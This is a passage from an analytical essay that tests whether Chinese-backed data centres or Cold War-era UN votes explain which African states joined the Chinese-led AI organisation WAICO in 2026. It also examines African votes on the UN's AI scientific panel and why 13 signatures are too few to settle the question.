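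History also helps predict which African states joined WAICO, an AI organisation, in 2026, though less well than Chinese data centres do. Eleven African states were among the 23 sponsors of the 1971 General Assembly resolution that gave China's UN seat to the government in Beijing: Algeria, Congo (Brazzaville), Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Mali, Mauritania, Sierra Leone, Somalia, Sudan, Tanzania and Zambia. Five of those 11 signed the WAICO agreement, or 45%, compared with eight of the other 43, or 19%. Chance would produce a gap like this about 8% of the time.

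### The cases that don't fit

Nigeria and Egypt have Huawei-built data centres, and Egypt also hosts a Huawei cloud region, but neither was on the August list. Both are large enough for China to have wanted them as founders. If a data centre gave Beijing much leverage over memberships, the two should have been among the first to sign.

Egypt needs American licences for advanced AI chips and receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, so it has reasons to be careful. However, its membership of BRICS, the group that includes China, Russia, India, Brazil and South Africa, suggests that it doesn't avoid Chinese-led diplomacy in general. Nigeria needs no chip licence. Either country may be slow to decide, or may see little use in an organisation whose budget and voting rules are still unclear.

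Zimbabwe is harder to explain. It has a Huawei-built data centre, a government under American sanctions for much of the past 25 years and a ruling party with ties to Beijing dating from the independence war. All three factors predict that Zimbabwe would sign, but it didn't. The table must therefore omit at least one cause of joining, possibly something as ordinary as a minister's travel schedule.

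Kenya and Lesotho each signed a large deal with an American company but then joined the Chinese-led WAICO. Kenya has also been a "major non-NATO ally" of the United States since President Biden gave it that status in 2024. The Microsoft project at Olkaria had stalled by July 2026, so Washington could not threaten to take away a working data centre. The prospect of reviving the project could still have given Kenya a reason to stay out of WAICO. Apparently that was not reason enough, or Washington did not ask Kenya to stay out.

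Lesotho signed the WAICO agreement only weeks after signing with Convalt. The American project has no lender or customer, so Lesotho's government had little to lose. Lesotho is also one of the six signatories with no Chinese-backed data centre on record, so it is a poor example of Chinese infrastructure influence as well. Neither agreement seems to have required much of Lesotho.

The table records no Chinese-backed data centre in Ethiopia, but Huawei and ZTE built the country's national mobile network. If the coding rule also counted mobile networks, Ethiopia and most of the continent would be in the Chinese-backed group. Huawei's equipment would then do little to explain why 13 African states signed and 41 did not, because nearly all of them have it.

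### The African votes on the UN scientific panel

In February 2026, the UN voted 117 to 2 in favor of its AI panel. No African state voted against it, and only Tunisia abstained. The UN's meeting summary names only the four countries that voted no or abstained, so it doesn't show whether each of the other 53 African states voted yes or did not vote.

The 117 yes votes allow a rough estimate of how many African states did not vote. Forty-one countries that did not abstain supported the European Union's statement welcoming the panel, and Britain and Russia voted yes. If all 41 also voted yes, the Group of 77 and China, which has more than 130 members, supplied at most about 75 of the yes votes. If African states turned out at the bloc's average rate, about 30 voted yes and more than 20 did not vote. African turnout may have differed from the bloc's average, so the real figures could be quite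 different.

States can quietly avoid offending either side by staying away from a vote, so the absences might hide influence. Seventy-two states cast no vote on the panel, compared with 22 in December 2025, when the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, on the use of AI in nuclear command systems (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). But much of the difference has a simpler explanation. The Assembly adopts dozens of disarmament resolutions together, and delegations come prepared for them, whereas the meeting on the panel lasted 41 minutes on a Thursday afternoon and dealt mostly with appointments.

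#### What the American request achieved

Before the vote, the American representative described the US AI export programme and the lenders behind it, including the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, according to the transcript in United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026). She said the United States would "export AI technology to countries that share our commitment to freedom and innovation", and ended by urging other delegations to vote no.

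In the speech, the United States offered technology and asked for votes, though it did not make one depend on the other. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, the largest supplier of AI technology. The African countries with American-backed projects did not, and neither did America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

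The failure is weaker evidence of how much Washington could achieve if it tried harder. Kuziemko and Werker's results suggest that a power pays for votes when they matter, and a single African vote could not have changed a result of 117 to 2. American officials had little reason to threaten a cloud contract over a vote they were certain to lose.

The yes votes are even weaker evidence of Chinese influence. China supported the panel, but so did Britain, Canada, Australia and the whole European Union. If Senegal voted yes, its reason could have been gratitude for the Diamniadio data centre, loyalty to the Group of 77 or a sincere wish for a scientific panel. A near-unanimous vote can show that a position is popular and that a request to oppose it failed, but not why each state supported it.

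### Why 13 signatures cannot settle it

The signatures vary more than the panel vote does, but there are too few of them to tell the explanations apart. Grouping the 54 states by just two possible causes, whether they have a Chinese-backed data centre and whether they sponsored the 1971 resolution, already produces very small groups.

| | Chinese-backed data centre | No record of one |
|---|---|---|
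| Sponsored the 1971 resolution | 2 of 2 signed | 3 of 9 signed |
| Did not sponsor it | 5 of 10 signed | 3 of 33 signed |

Countries with a Chinese-backed centre signed more often in both rows, so old support for Beijing does not fully explain the link. This slightly supports the influence argument. But the top row contains only two countries with a centre, Tanzania and Zambia, and different decisions by those two governments would have reversed the comparison there. Adding economic size would split the 13 signatories among eight groups. Adding debt to China, type of government and trade would leave most groups with one country or none.

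More years of data would normally help, but WAICO is only a few months old, and each African state has made one decision about it. Future data will also be harder to interpret, because joining WAICO could itself lead to infrastructure deals. For example, a Chinese company might win a data-centre contract in Togo in 2027 through WAICO's matching service because Togo joined.

Older votes on digital policy, particularly those that divided the Assembly, are a better test. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a UN cybercrime treaty. Russia led the proposal with Chinese support, and the United States opposed it. A researcher could compare the votes of African states that already had Chinese-built digital projects with the votes of those that did not, and check how each had voted on similar questions before the projects began. The study would still have to account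 for selection, but every state would have had a real choice.

Ratification of the WAICO agreement could provide another test, because governments will ratify it on different dates. If China offered a loan, debt relief or a new data centre to a hesitant signatory shortly before its parliament voted, while signatories that had already ratified got nothing, the timing would resemble the pattern that Kuziemko and Werker found on the Security Council. Such an offer would be much stronger evidence of an exchange than a data centre that Huawei finished five years before WAICO existed.
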